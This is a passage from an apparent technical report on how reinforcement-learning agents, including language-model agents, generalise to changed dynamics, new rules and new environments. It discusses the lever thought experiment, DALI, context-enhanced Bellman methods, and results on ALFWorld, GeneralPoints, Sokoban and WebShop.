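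Other changes alter the transition law itself. An earlier example added a rule that the agent cannot lift the ball while the ball is directly above the box. Changing the numbers in the old law cannot produce this effect, because that law did not depend on where the ball was relative to the box.

The difference matters because magnitudes have an order, so an experimenter can test gravity between two trained values or beyond them. A small change in gravity usually has a small effect on what happens next, but it can have a large effect on success. An agent that jumps at 4.5 metres per second rises 1.03 metres when g is 9.8 but only 0.99 metres when g is 10.2, so a 4 per cent increase in gravity makes it miss a one-metre ledge.

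Whether the agent knows about a change is a separate matter, and it applies to both kinds.

| | Announced | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Changed magnitude** | A display shows the strength of gravity | The agent finds out by moving |
| **Changed rule** | A sign says which lever opens the door | The agent finds out by pulling a lever |

### Two levers and one door

Two identical levers stand in front of a closed door. In world A the left lever opens the door, and in world B the right lever does. The two worlds look the same, and the agent can pull only one lever.

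Since the agent receives the same input in both worlds, it must choose the left lever with the same probability, q, in both. It therefore succeeds with probability q in world A and 1 − q in world B. Its mean success rate is

(q + (1 − q)) / 2 = 1/2

whatever q is. Training can change q but not the mean. An agent trained only in world A learns to pull the left lever, which always works there and never works in world B. An agent that chooses at random succeeds half the time in each. With n levers and n equally likely worlds, the same argument gives a mean of 1/n.

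The agent that had to guess which meaning belonged to "above" and which to "below" faced a similar limit because it didn't know what the instruction required. When the dynamics change, the agent may instead understand the task completely and lack only one fact about the world.

A second pull helps if the agent remembers the first. It can pull one lever and, if the door stays shut, pull the other.

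| What the agent has | Success in world A | Success in world B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pull | q | 1 − q | 0.5 |
| Two pulls, no memory | 1 − (1 − q)² | 1 − q² | At most 0.75 |
| Two pulls and memory | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One pull and a sign that it can read | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, each lever is assumed to spring back, so the scene looks the same before both pulls. If a lever stayed down, the agent could see which one it had already tried and would not need memory.

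Success on the second pull counts as adaptation, even if both pulls come in one episode. Memory helps only when the agent can still solve the task after a mistake. If pulling the wrong lever ended the episode, the mean would again be 0.5.

### The principle of unchanged optimality

*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) proposes that tests be designed so that a single policy is optimal in every training and test environment. This rule excludes the one-pull version of the lever task.

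Image classification normally meets this requirement without special effort. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after someone changes its brightness, so one classifier can label both versions correctly. In reinforcement learning, two environments can look identical but require different actions.

Irpan and Song's main example comes from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents control simulated robots. In many of its tasks, the agent observes only the position and velocity of each joint. If the experimenter changes gravity, the agent can't detect the change from a single observation, because gravity affects how velocity changes over time. If the best action under weak gravity differs from the best action under strong gravity, a policy that uses only the current observation can't choose the best action in both cases.

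Some policy will still have the highest average reward across all the environments, though it may not be the best policy in any one of them. Irpan and Song accept that this may be enough for someone who wants a robust agent. They also expect that, as the number of training environments grows, learning will pull the policy towards an average of the best policies for each environment, and that average can perform poorly. For example, if a driver has to steer 30 degrees left in one environment and 30 degrees right in another to avoid a hidden obstacle, averaging the two means driving straight into it.

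One remedy is to add the changed parameter to the agent's observation. The separate transition laws then become a single law that takes gravity as an input, and one policy can select the best action for each value. Another remedy is to give the policy a record of recent states and actions so that it can infer the parameter. Irpan and Song describe an earlier method that combines the two by training a policy with the true parameter as an input, then training a second network to estimate that parameter from recent experience. The method replaces the true value with this estimate at test time.

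Irpan (2019), in *Recent RL Papers I've Worked On*, advises designers who change the dynamics to make the change observable to the policy. This principle excludes any zero-shot test in which the best action depends on a hidden change the agent has had no chance to discover, but it allows hidden changes that leave the best action the same. For example, if gravity falls slightly but the agent should still walk straight ahead, the same policy can be optimal before and after the change.

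But a record of experience doesn't fully satisfy the principle, because the record is empty when the agent takes its first action. Suppose opening the door earns a reward of 1, discounted by 0.99 for each step of delay. An agent that tries the left lever first earns 1 in world A and 0.99 in world B, where pulling the right lever first would have earned 1. No policy is optimal in both worlds. The loss is trivial here, and it disappears if the experimenter measures success without discounting. It can be large in a task where an early mistake greatly reduces the reward.

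The principle also guarantees that a suitable policy exists, but not that training will find it. Suppose a sign in front of the levers shows a 7 in world A and a 9 in world B, and the agent never saw either number in training. The policy "pull left for 7 and right for 9" is optimal in both worlds, so the test meets the principle, but nothing the agent has learned favours that policy over its opposite. Irpan and Song consider training and test environments drawn from the same distribution, where this problem is less severe.

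If a test breaks the principle, the experimenter can still interpret the score by comparing it with the best score possible given the available information. On the one-pull lever task, that best score is a mean of 0.5, which looks like a serious failure to generalise if it is compared with the score of an agent that knows which lever works.

### Giving the agent a short history

Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) applied the principle to a benchmark in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents control simulated robots and learn to balance objectives such as speed and energy use, while gravity, friction and other properties vary between episodes. As in Irpan and Song's example, the robots normally observe only positions and velocities. Teoh and colleagues therefore gave each agent its two previous states and actions as well as its current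 state.

Even a history this short can reveal properties such as gravity. If a falling object speeds up from 1.00 to 1.98 metres per second in a tenth of a second, gravity must be about 9.8 metres per second squared. But the history has to include an event that depends on the property. For example, a robot can't learn the floor's friction while it is in mid-air. On its first step, the agent in this benchmark has no history, only copies of its starting state and zeros in place of earlier actions.

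On a scale where 1 means matching the best known set of trade-offs between objectives, the leading algorithm scored 0.56 with a one-legged hopping robot, 0.28 with a two-legged running robot and 0.41 with a humanoid. The history contains some information about the dynamics, but these scores don't show whether the agents extracted this information but failed to act on it, or needed a longer history.

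The hopping robot also shows why one fixed behaviour may not suit every environment. The best policy leaned forward on a normal floor to cover more distance, but the best policy on a slippery floor, where leaning is dangerous, stayed upright. An agent trained on a single combined reward learned one behaviour for all floors and failed in the harshest conditions.

That comparison favours the agents with several objectives, because Teoh and colleagues picked each one's highest-scoring policy separately in each test environment. The single-reward agent had the same number of attempts but used one policy for all of them. Choosing between leaning and standing upright after seeing which scored better on ice requires information about the ice, so the result is not zero-shot transfer by any one policy.

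### Inferring the hidden parameter inside a world model

The Dreamer algorithm learns a world model of its environment and trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. The model has a memory, so it can in principle infer unusually strong or weak gravity from what it has observed, but the same memory also has to track everything else that happens in the episode.

Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, add a separate network for the hidden parameter. Their method, DALI, works as follows:

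1. An encoder reads the observations and actions from the last K steps and compresses them into a short list of numbers, z.
2. A second network predicts the next observation from the current observation, the current action and z.
3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error of this prediction, ‖o′ − f(o, a, z)‖².
4. The world model receives z along with each observation, and the policy learns from the sequences that the world model imagines.

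The encoder isn't given the value of gravity. But if the current observation and action don't reveal that value, the second network can predict better when z carries information about it, so the encoder learns to include that information in z. At test time the weights are fixed and only z changes. Röder and colleagues call this zero-shot generalisation, though in this report's terms it is adaptation through memory.

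They also prove that a short window of experience can be enough to identify the parameter. For one typical setting, they estimate that about 64 steps would be enough, compared with episodes of 1,000 steps. The proof assumes that the agent explores enough for different parameters to produce distinguishable experience. An agent that never touches the two levers learns nothing about them, however long its window. The proof covers only how much information z contains, so it doesn't establish how much reward the agent earns.

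The experiments used two simulated tasks. In one, the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup, and gravity and string length vary. In the other, a two-legged robot walks, and gravity and motor strength vary. Training covered gravity from 4.9 to 14.7, and the extrapolation tests went down to 0.98 and up to 19.6. Röder and colleagues compared DALI with Dreamer trained on the same varied environments, and with agents given the true parameter values. The table shows extrapolation scores over ten training runs. DALI and the agents given the true values each had two versions, and the table shows the better one. The Dreamer scores are calculated from the percentage improvements that Röder and colleagues report.

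| Task and observations | Dreamer | Told the true values | DALI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and cup, measurements | About 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Ball and cup, images | About 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Walking, measurements | About 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Within the trained range, all the methods scored between 0.92 and 0.97, so hidden dynamics caused little difficulty there. Either Dreamer's ordinary memory was sufficient, or the policy was robust enough not to need the exact dynamics.

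Outside that range, DALI scored nearly twice as high as Dreamer with the ball and cup, but Dreamer's score was very low. A randomly chosen DALI run beat a randomly chosen Dreamer run only somewhat more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the remaining shortfall may be unavoidable, since a very short string or very weak gravity could make the task harder for any agent. An agent trained at those extreme values would be a better standard of comparison.

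The middle column is more surprising, because the agents given the true values did worse than DALI in all three rows. Röder and colleagues suggest that these agents overfitted to the values they saw in training. A network trained only on values up to 14.7 has not been trained to respond to 19.6, so that value can be of little use to the agent even though it contains all the necessary information. The pattern did not hold with images of the walking robot, where an agent given the true values scored 0.78 and DALI 0.76.

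Röder and colleagues also examined what z encoded by changing one of its eight numbers and having the world model predict the result. The predicted ball swung faster and on a shorter string, as if gravity had increased and the string had shrunk. For small swings, a pendulum's period is 2π√(L/g), where L is the string's length and g is gravity, so doubling gravity has the same effect on the period as halving the string. Either change reduces the period from about 1.10 seconds, with the default string and gravity, to about 0.78. Training an encoder to predict motion therefore favours learning the ratio L/g over separating the two causes.

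### Extending one training environment by calculation

DALI learns from many training environments and needs some experience of the test environment. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, train an agent in a single environment and calculate what would have happened in slightly different ones. Their agent needs the parameter's value at test time, so the method only applies to changes the agent is told about.

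It builds on the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the reward it brings and the value of what follows:

Q(s, a, c) = E[R + γ Q(s′, a′, c)]

Here c is the context parameter, such as gravity, and Q is the expected total discounted reward for taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Learning Q for a new value of c normally requires transitions from an environment with that value. Chapman and colleagues instead use linear approximations of the transition law and the reward function around the training value c₀, and call the result the context-enhanced Bellman equation.

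When transitions are deterministic, so that s′ = f(s, a, c), the agent can apply the idea to individual experiences:

1. The agent records a transition in the training environment: state s, action a, reward r and next state s′.
2. The algorithm picks a small change in the parameter, Δc.
3. It moves the next state to s′ + (∂f/∂c)Δc.
4. It changes the reward to r + (∂R/∂c)Δc + (∂R/∂s′)(∂f/∂c)Δc. The last term covers the effect on reward of arriving in a different state.
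5. It labels the altered transition with c₀ + Δc and trains the agent on it.

For the falling object, ∂f/∂g is −τ. Suppose the agent records a fall from rest lasting τ = 0.1 seconds at g = 9.8, which ends with a velocity of −0.98. For g = 11.8, the algorithm adds −0.1 × 2 and gets −1.18. This is exact because velocity is linear in g.

The method is only approximate where the relationship is curved. A pendulum's motion depends on g/L, which is 9.8 when L is 1. The approximation gives 7.84 when L is 1.2, but the true value is 8.17, an error of 0.33. When L is 1.1, the error is only 0.09. Halving the change in length cuts the error to about a quarter, and Chapman and colleagues prove a similar result for the whole value function:

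‖Q_approx − Q_true‖ ≤ C ‖c − c₀‖²

The constant C depends on how sharply the transitions and rewards curve, on the discount factor, and on how strongly the policy reacts to changes in the state. A further proof shows that a policy close to optimal under the approximation is close to optimal in the real environment, provided the two value functions are close.

The guarantee for deterministic environments requires heavier discounting than researchers normally use. If taking the same action in two nearby states leaves them as far apart as before, the proof requires γ(1 + L_π) to be less than 1, where L_π is the most the policy's action can change per unit of change in the state. With γ = 0.99, L_π has to be below about 0.01, so the agent could hardly adjust its actions to the state. The method may still work well when these conditions aren't met, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

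Chapman and colleagues compared training on their calculated data with ordinary training in one environment and with training in real neighbouring environments. In a pendulum task with varying gravity and a varying target, the calculated data gave consistently better results than ordinary training. It usually did about as well as data from real neighbouring environments, and in some cases much better. This is encouraging because the calculated data came from a single environment.

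The pendulum test, though, confounds changed dynamics with changed reward. The target angle depends on gravity, mass and length whenever the target torque is not zero, so changing gravity also changes what earns reward. A simpler test has the same problem because its context parameter appears in both the transition law and the reward. Two tests with more complex simulated robots varied only the target direction or speed, so they provide no evidence about changed dynamics.

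The method also does not extend easily to changed rules. A designer could connect the two lever worlds with a parameter c, the probability that the right-hand lever works. The transition probabilities would then change smoothly with c and have a derivative. But that derivative is the difference between the two rules, so anyone who can calculate it already knows the new rule.

### Reading a description of the new rules

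Some changes in dynamics can be described in writing but not by a single number. If a sign reads "the right lever opens the door", an agent that understands it can open the door on its first pull.

An agent trained from scratch has to learn what the words mean during training. The experimenter could train it in many rooms where the sign is always true and the working lever varies. To test whether the agent can apply a new rule, the experimenter would then combine familiar words in a new way, for example "the lever behind the box opens the door". The agent has to connect the sentence to the effect of an action, and in longer tasks it also has to work out how the rule affects its plan.

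Success alone doesn't prove that the agent used the description, because it might have guessed correctly or tried both levers. A better test compares true, blank and false signs, with one pull per trial and the working lever chosen at random. An agent that follows the sign will succeed every time when it is true, half the time when it is blank and never when it is false. An agent that ignores the sign will succeed half the time in all three cases. Vijay and colleagues used the same logic when they edited their agent's knowledge graph and found that the agent's behaviour changed accordingly.

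The false sign is useful only as a diagnostic. If a sensible agent had a second pull, it would notice that the sign was wrong and try the other lever, which requires weighing what it has read against what it has seen. A similar conflict arises when a pretrained language model plays a card game under altered rules, since its training text probably described the usual rules.

### When a lock starts to depend on size

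Some rule changes also introduce a novel relation. Suppose that in training a key opens a lock of the same colour, as in Box-World. Keys and locks also come in different sizes, but no training task depends on size. In the test, a key opens a lock if it is larger than the lock, and colour no longer matters.

| Key | Lock | Result in training | Result in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, size 2 | Red, size 3 | Opens | Stays shut |
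| Blue, size 4 | Red, size 3 | Stays shut | Opens |

Like the rule about lifting the ball, the new lock rule both changes the dynamics and introduces a novel relation, "larger than". If the agent fails, we cannot tell from a single score whether it was unable to compare sizes or could compare them but never discovered that size had become important.

The experimenter can separate a novel relation from changed dynamics by putting the relation in a goal. A goal such as "put a key beside a smaller lock" requires the agent to compare sizes but doesn't change how any lock works. This goal can appear in training or in the test, depending on what the experimenter wants to isolate.

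| What is new in the test | Do training goals require size? | Test goal | Lock rule in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation only | No | Put a key beside a smaller lock | Same colour |
| Dynamics only | Yes | Open the lock | Larger key |
| Both | No | Open the lock | Larger key |

The last two rows use the same test, so if the agents have had equal amounts of training, a difference between their scores shows how much training on the relation helps. In the first row, an agent trained from scratch won't have learned the word "smaller", so the experimenter can let it learn the goal from reward, with as many attempts as the agents have in the lock tests.

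If the lock rule is hidden, an agent allowed repeated attempts can also open the lock by trial and error. With three keys, only one of which works, an agent that remembers its failures will succeed in two attempts on average without learning anything about size. The experimenter should therefore add a second room with different keys and record the first key the agent tries there. If the agent has learned only to try every key, that first choice will be correct about a third of the time.

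An agent may make a correct first choice without comparing the key with the lock. If any key is larger than the lock, the largest key is, so the agent can succeed by always taking the largest one. This strategy no longer works in a room with one key, one locked door and a longer open route to the same goal. There, the agent should carry the key to the door only if the key is larger than the lock, and otherwise take the longer route. The experimenter can pair a size 3 key with locks of size 2 and 4, and a size 3 lock with keys of size 2 and 4, so that neither size alone is enough to choose correctly in every case.

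## What counts as unseen for a pretrained language model

An experimenter who trains an agent from scratch can list everything it has practised, and so can check whether any training task depended on size or on one object lying above another. An agent built on a pretrained language model has already had extensive training before reinforcement learning on the experimenter's tasks begins. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next word in a vast collection of books, web pages and other documents. Its developers then usually fine-tuned it, continuing its training on narrower material either by having it imitate correct answers or by rewarding its own successful attempts.

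"Unseen" has two meanings for a pretrained language model. A relation or rule can be absent from the reinforcement learning tasks, or absent from both those tasks and the pretraining text. Suppose a model learns by reinforcement to put the ball left or right of the box, and then receives the instruction "put the ball above the box". No reinforcement learning task used "above", but the pretraining text surely did. To predict the word "below" in "the lamp hangs above the table, so the table is below the lamp", a model has to use the relation. Predicting text is also a training task, so "above" is not a novel relation for this model.

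Absence from pretraining is much harder to establish. Developers often don't publish the text they used. Even if they did, searching it for a relation's name would not be enough, because a model may have learned the relation under another name or be able to define it from relations it knows. An experimenter can still measure how well the model does before reinforcement learning begins, or invent a task that no earlier text could describe.

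### Held-out chores in ALFWorld

ALFWorld, the text-based household simulator that Li and colleagues used to test learned world models, has six kinds of task. The agent may have to put an object somewhere, examine one under a light, put away two objects ("pick two"), or clean, heat or cool an object before putting it away. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on four of these and withheld "cool" and "pick two". The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

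| Method | Pick | Look | Clean | Heat | Cool (held out) | Pick two (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 91.9 | 52.9 | 48.4 | 44.8 | 42.8 | 21.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 95.5 | 83.0 | 67.9 | 86.6 | 58.1 | 36.0 |
| Meta-reinforcement learning | 97.7 | 100.0 | 90.2 | 89.5 | 81.0 | 50.2 |

"Cools", as in a fridge that cools an apple, is a relation between two objects, like "opens". None of the four kinds of task used in training involves cooling, so the relation is new to the agent in the first sense, but not in the second, because ordinary text often mentions refrigerators. The first row supports this. With instructions alone, the model completed 42.8 per cent of the cooling tasks, almost the same as its score on heating, which would be very unlikely unless training on text had provided some information about what a fridge is for.

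The pretraining text is less likely to have taught the model how to work efficiently in this simulator. But heating tasks give close practice for cooling tasks, since both require the agent to find an object, take it to an appliance, use the appliance and carry the object to its destination. The rise from 42.8 to 58.1 per cent probably reflects this practice more than any new knowledge about cooling. ALFWorld was also published years before Qwen3, so the model may even have trained on descriptions of it.

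"Pick two" contains no new relation in either sense. The agent has to do twice what it learned to do once, and keep track of which object it has already moved. Yet every method scored lower on it than on the other held-out task, so a held-out task can evidently be difficult for reasons other than unfamiliarity. The gap between the two scores existed before ordinary reinforcement learning, which raised both by about 15 points.

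Meta-reinforcement learning did much better on both, but the comparison depends on the number of attempts. In this method, the agent gets up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong and starts again with the reflection and the earlier attempt in its input. If gₙ is the return from attempt n, counting from zero, training maximises the expected value of

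G = g₀ + 0.6 g₁ + 0.36 g₂

A success on the second attempt still earns 60 per cent of the credit, so the agent has a reason to use its first attempt to gather information. Jiang and colleagues report scores by attempt for three other environments. In the puzzle game MineSweeper, their agent solved 44.1 per cent of tasks on the first attempt and 74.4 per cent within three attempts. The best ordinary agent solved 52.0 per cent on the first attempt and 55.1 per cent within three. Most of their agent's advantage in MineSweeper came from adaptation.

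The ALFWorld table does not list the number of attempts allowed per task. If three were allowed, an agent with an independent 42.5 per cent chance of success on each attempt would complete 81 per cent of the tasks, which is about the untrained model's score on cooling. Real attempts are rarely independent, and an ordinary agent tends to repeat its mistakes, but the calculation shows why 81.0 per cent cannot be treated as a zero-shot score.

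An experimenter could measure what pretraining contributes by altering the appliances. In one version, the fridge and the microwave get invented names and nothing in the room shows which of them cools, so the agent has to try them, as with the two levers. In another, the fridge heats and the microwave cools. An agent that relies on what it learned from text will then choose wrongly on its first attempt, and can correct this only through experience in the altered simulator. If first-attempt success fell sharply between the original version and the one with invented names, that would show the agent had relied heavily on knowing what the names mean.

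### A card game with a changed rule

A new rule can also conflict with what an agent learned in fine-tuning. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested this with the card game GeneralPoints. The model receives four cards and has to write a formula that uses each card's value exactly once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during fine-tuning, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt states the rule in both cases, so one policy can be optimal under both rules, as Irpan and Song's principle requires.

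Under the training rule, a queen counts as 10, so 10 + 2 + 3 × 4 is a correct answer for a queen, a 2, a 3 and a 4. Under the test rule, the queen counts as 12, so that formula is invalid, but 12 × 2 × (4 − 3) works. The same answer to the same hand now has a different result, as it could under changed dynamics, although here the change is in the rule for checking answers. People play card games with both sets of values, so the new rule probably appears in the pretraining data and is unseen only relative to fine-tuning.

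In a separate test, Chu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on pictures of black cards and tested it on red ones. The context was new because the cards looked different, but the rule stayed the same.

Chu and colleagues first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates correct answers, so that it would reply in the right format. They then trained the resulting model further with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives success rates in the changed game.

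| Change in the test | Starting point | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, cards as pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Red suits, cards as pictures | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |

The same pattern was stronger in a navigation task. The model learned to follow street directions by choosing compass headings such as "north", and then had to choose turns such as "left". The share of individual steps it got right rose from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3 per cent with SFT.

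Reinforcement learning raised the score under the new card rule by only 3 or 4 points, and the model still failed about 85 per cent of the time, although many later researchers quoted the conclusion in the paper's title. The score also isn't purely zero-shot, because after each answer the model received feedback from a checking program on whether it was right, and could try again with that feedback in its input. Reinforcement learning improved the score under the new rule by 0.48 points when Chu and colleagues allowed one check, and by 5.99 points when they allowed ten.

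The face-card test also changes two things at once. A model trained only on values from 1 to 10 has to follow a new rule and do arithmetic with 11, 12 and 13, so a low score could result from failing at either.

### Knowing the game but ignoring the instruction

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, separated the two parts of this test. In some tests, the face cards all counted as 5 or all as 7, which changed the rule but required only familiar numbers. In others, they all counted as 12, or the jack, queen and king counted as 11, 12 and 13. The researchers also recorded whether each answer was valid, meaning that it used the stated card values in a legal equation, even if the result was not 24. Most answers were valid early in SFT, but the proportion usually fell sharply as training continued.

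A second check used a "fake environment", in which the prompt states a new rule but the scoring follows the old one, so a model can score highly only by ignoring the prompt. After SFT on bare answers, Llama-3.1-8B solved 71 per cent of ordinary hands and none of the hands in which face cards counted as 5. It solved 68 per cent in the fake environment, which shows that it could still play the game but followed the training rule whatever the prompt stated.

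The results were similar in the standard version of Sokoban, with boxes and targets. After training with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", Qwen2.5-7B solved 98 per cent of ordinary puzzles. It solved none when the prompt renamed the commands 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the fake version, where the old names still worked, it solved 93 per cent. In the card game, by contrast, Qwen still had some success when face cards counted as 5 or 7, and it scored only 1 per cent in the fake environment.

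Lin, Sang and colleagues suspected that the fixed prompt was responsible. If every training example gives the face cards the same value, a model can ignore the sentence stating that value and still perform just as well in training. They therefore varied the rule during training and stated the correct values each time. They also tried training on written-out reasoning along with the answers. The table gives Llama's success rates in the card game.

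| Training | Ordinary rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 12 | Worth 11, 12, 13 | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, one rule | 71% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning, one rule | 96% | 91% | 83% | 86% | 0% |
| Reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 90% | 89% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 72% | 76% | 0% |

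Varying the rule was enough to make the model follow a new one, as long as the arithmetic was familiar. In the second row, it solved 64 per cent of hands when face cards counted as 5, but only 6 per cent when they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Chu and colleagues' original test had therefore combined an instruction the model ignored with numbers it could not handle. Written-out reasoning largely solved the problem with the numbers.

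Varied training also changes what counts as unseen. A model that has learned to apply several stated rules has practised reading the rule, so a new set of card values is another instance of a familiar kind of instruction. The same is true in Sokoban, where the researchers replaced the four commands with random words in every training example. Qwen then solved 84 to 92 per cent of puzzles with command names it had not seen. Varied training made the model more reliable, but this test is easier than a first change of rule after training in which the rule never varied.

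These results don't all support SFT equally. In Sokoban, the correct answers came from a search algorithm, so SFT coped with renamed commands without any help from reinforcement learning. But the written-out reasoning consisted of correct solutions from another model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin, Sang and colleagues had first trained with reinforcement learning on the same game. SFT may therefore have passed on a skill that reinforcement learning produced. The researchers also picked each model's best checkpoint by its average score across the tests, which makes all these scores somewhat optimistic.

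Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, studied the source and quantity of the fine-tuning data. They trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on other kinds of reasoning, including science questions and planning. In the usual comparison, SFT gets one correct answer per problem, while reinforcement learning uses eight attempts. When they gave SFT as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had used, about 39,000, Qwen2.5-7B's scores on other reasoning came close to those of the reinforcement-trained model. Adding incorrect attempts, for a total of about 138,000, removed the remaining difference.

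The best mixture of answers did better than reinforcement learning, but 90 per cent of it came from the model that Hou and colleagues had already trained by reinforcement learning. The other 10 per cent came from a larger, stronger model, Qwen3-14B. In the smaller datasets, the best split was 70 to 30. Training only on Qwen3-14B's answers gave worse results on other reasoning than training only on those of the reinforcement-trained model.

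Their explanation is that a larger dataset contains more of the rarely used methods for solving a problem. In a simplified mathematical model of this, each training problem has K correct methods, one common in the data and the others rare, and each test problem has clues for only one method. Reinforcement learning learns all K methods equally. SFT learns only those common enough in its data, and its accuracy is at most one half on tests that need only methods with a frequency of 1/K or less. The proof covers a one-layer network after a single update, so it illustrates the explanation but does not establish that large models learn this way.

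Hou and colleagues' tests don't change any rules. Science questions are outside the mathematics training data, but the pretraining text contains a great deal of science. The results are therefore evidence about how widely fine-tuning improves reasoning, and only indirect evidence about the card-game dispute. Together, the two replies to Chu and colleagues cast doubt on the idea that SFT fails because imitation is inherently limited, but they don't show how well SFT would do without data from a model trained by reinforcement.

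### New tasks and new environments

The card game and the ALFWorld chores each test an agent within a single environment. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, argue that researchers should separate this kind of test from one in a new environment. In the first kind, the experimenter divides an environment's tasks into a training set and a test set. The states, actions and dynamics are the same in both, so what the agent has learned about the effects of its actions still applies. In the second kind, the states, actions and dynamics may all differ from those in training. Liu, Guan and colleagues point out that much of the reported evidence that reinforcement learning generalises comes from the first kind of test.

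Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, ran both kinds of test with the same models. They used ALFWorld, BabyAI, WebShop (a simulated online shop), SearchQA (question answering with a search engine) and TextCraft (a crafting game). Training Qwen2.5-7B only on the easier WebShop tasks raised its success rate on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5 per cent. The harder tasks were new, but the shop worked in the same way.

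They then trained the model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five. Scores in bold are from the training environment.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| WebShop | **86.50** | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | **46.12** | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | **80.88** | 31.50 | 77.95 |
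| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | **92.00** | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | **88.79** |

Training raised the score by an average of 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in other environments. Some of the gains in other environments have a plausible cause. For example, after training in SearchQA, the model searched the shop using the important details of a request instead of pasting in the whole request as it had before.

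The worst result came from training in BabyAI, which cut the model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. Researchers call this negative transfer, because the agent did worse than it had with no training. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to a difference in the information the environments give the agent. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step and WebShop doesn't, so an agent that had come to depend on the list would have trouble without it.

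That explanation is reasonable but incomplete. If losing the list were the main problem, models trained in BabyAI should do worse in every environment that lacks one. But the larger model improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, neither of which provides a list. After the same training, the smaller Qwen2.5-3B's score rose from 15.30 to 28.36 in WebShop and fell from 13.19 to 4.50 in ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues could test the explanation directly by training a model in BabyAI without the list, or by adding a list to WebShop.

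Moving from BabyAI to WebShop changes nearly everything that the earlier classifications separate:

- The starting states are shop pages in place of rooms in a grid.
- The observations are structured pages of product details, and the list of valid actions has gone.
- The commands are different, and so are their effects.
- The reward depends on buying a suitable product, not on moving to or handling objects.
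- The useful relations are different too, such as whether a product matches a description.

The shop also requires knowledge of the world that BabyAI does not. A contextual MDP needs the same states and actions in every context, so the two environments hardly belong to one unless we count every possible string of text as a state or an action. The fall of 18 points is good evidence that training in one environment can harm performance in another, but it is a confounded measure of how the model copes with changed dynamics, a novel relation or a new context.

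Liu and colleagues found negative transfer much more often. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban or SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and tested them in the others. In 16 of 18 comparisons, training lowered the score in the other environment.

Their starting points may explain some of the difference. The original Llama almost never succeeded in WebShop, so Liu and colleagues gave it 20 steps of reinforcement learning there before the experiment. A later fall in its WebShop score is therefore partly the loss of a skill it had just learned. For another version, they added an SFT warm-up on examples from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, but not Sokoban. The table shows how each version's scores changed after further training in a single environment.

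| Reinforcement learning in | Tested in | Test environment in the warm-up? | Version without warm-up | Version with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.0 | 38.3 → 34.0 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 12.8 | 14.1 → 9.0 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 14.0 | 14.1 → 9.8 |

The warm-up reduced the damage in the environments it covered and seems to have increased it in Sokoban, which it did not cover. Calling all four tests "out of domain" hides this difference. An environment left out of the final training stage can still have appeared in an earlier one, so experimenters need to check every stage between pretraining and the test. The warm-up examples from ALFWorld and WebShop were the model's own attempts, including failed ones, so even low-quality exposure may matter.

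Surface resemblance was a poor guide to which training would transfer. In both SciWorld and ALFWorld, the agent handles objects in a simulated building, but a warmed-up model scored 13.0 per cent in SciWorld after training in Sokoban and 10.0 per cent after training in ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues suggest that training in environments with longer descriptions and longer plans does less damage to other skills. They call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive because they had only four environments to compare.

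They tested part of the idea by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions during training, without changing the task or its rules. After training in Sokoban, the version without the warm-up scored 24.8 per cent in WebShop, up from 15.0 without the added details. But the details lowered its Sokoban scores by 2 or 3 points after training in WebShop or ALFWorld. What an agent sees during training therefore affects what it keeps, but adding more text does not always help.

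### Problems designed to be unfamiliar

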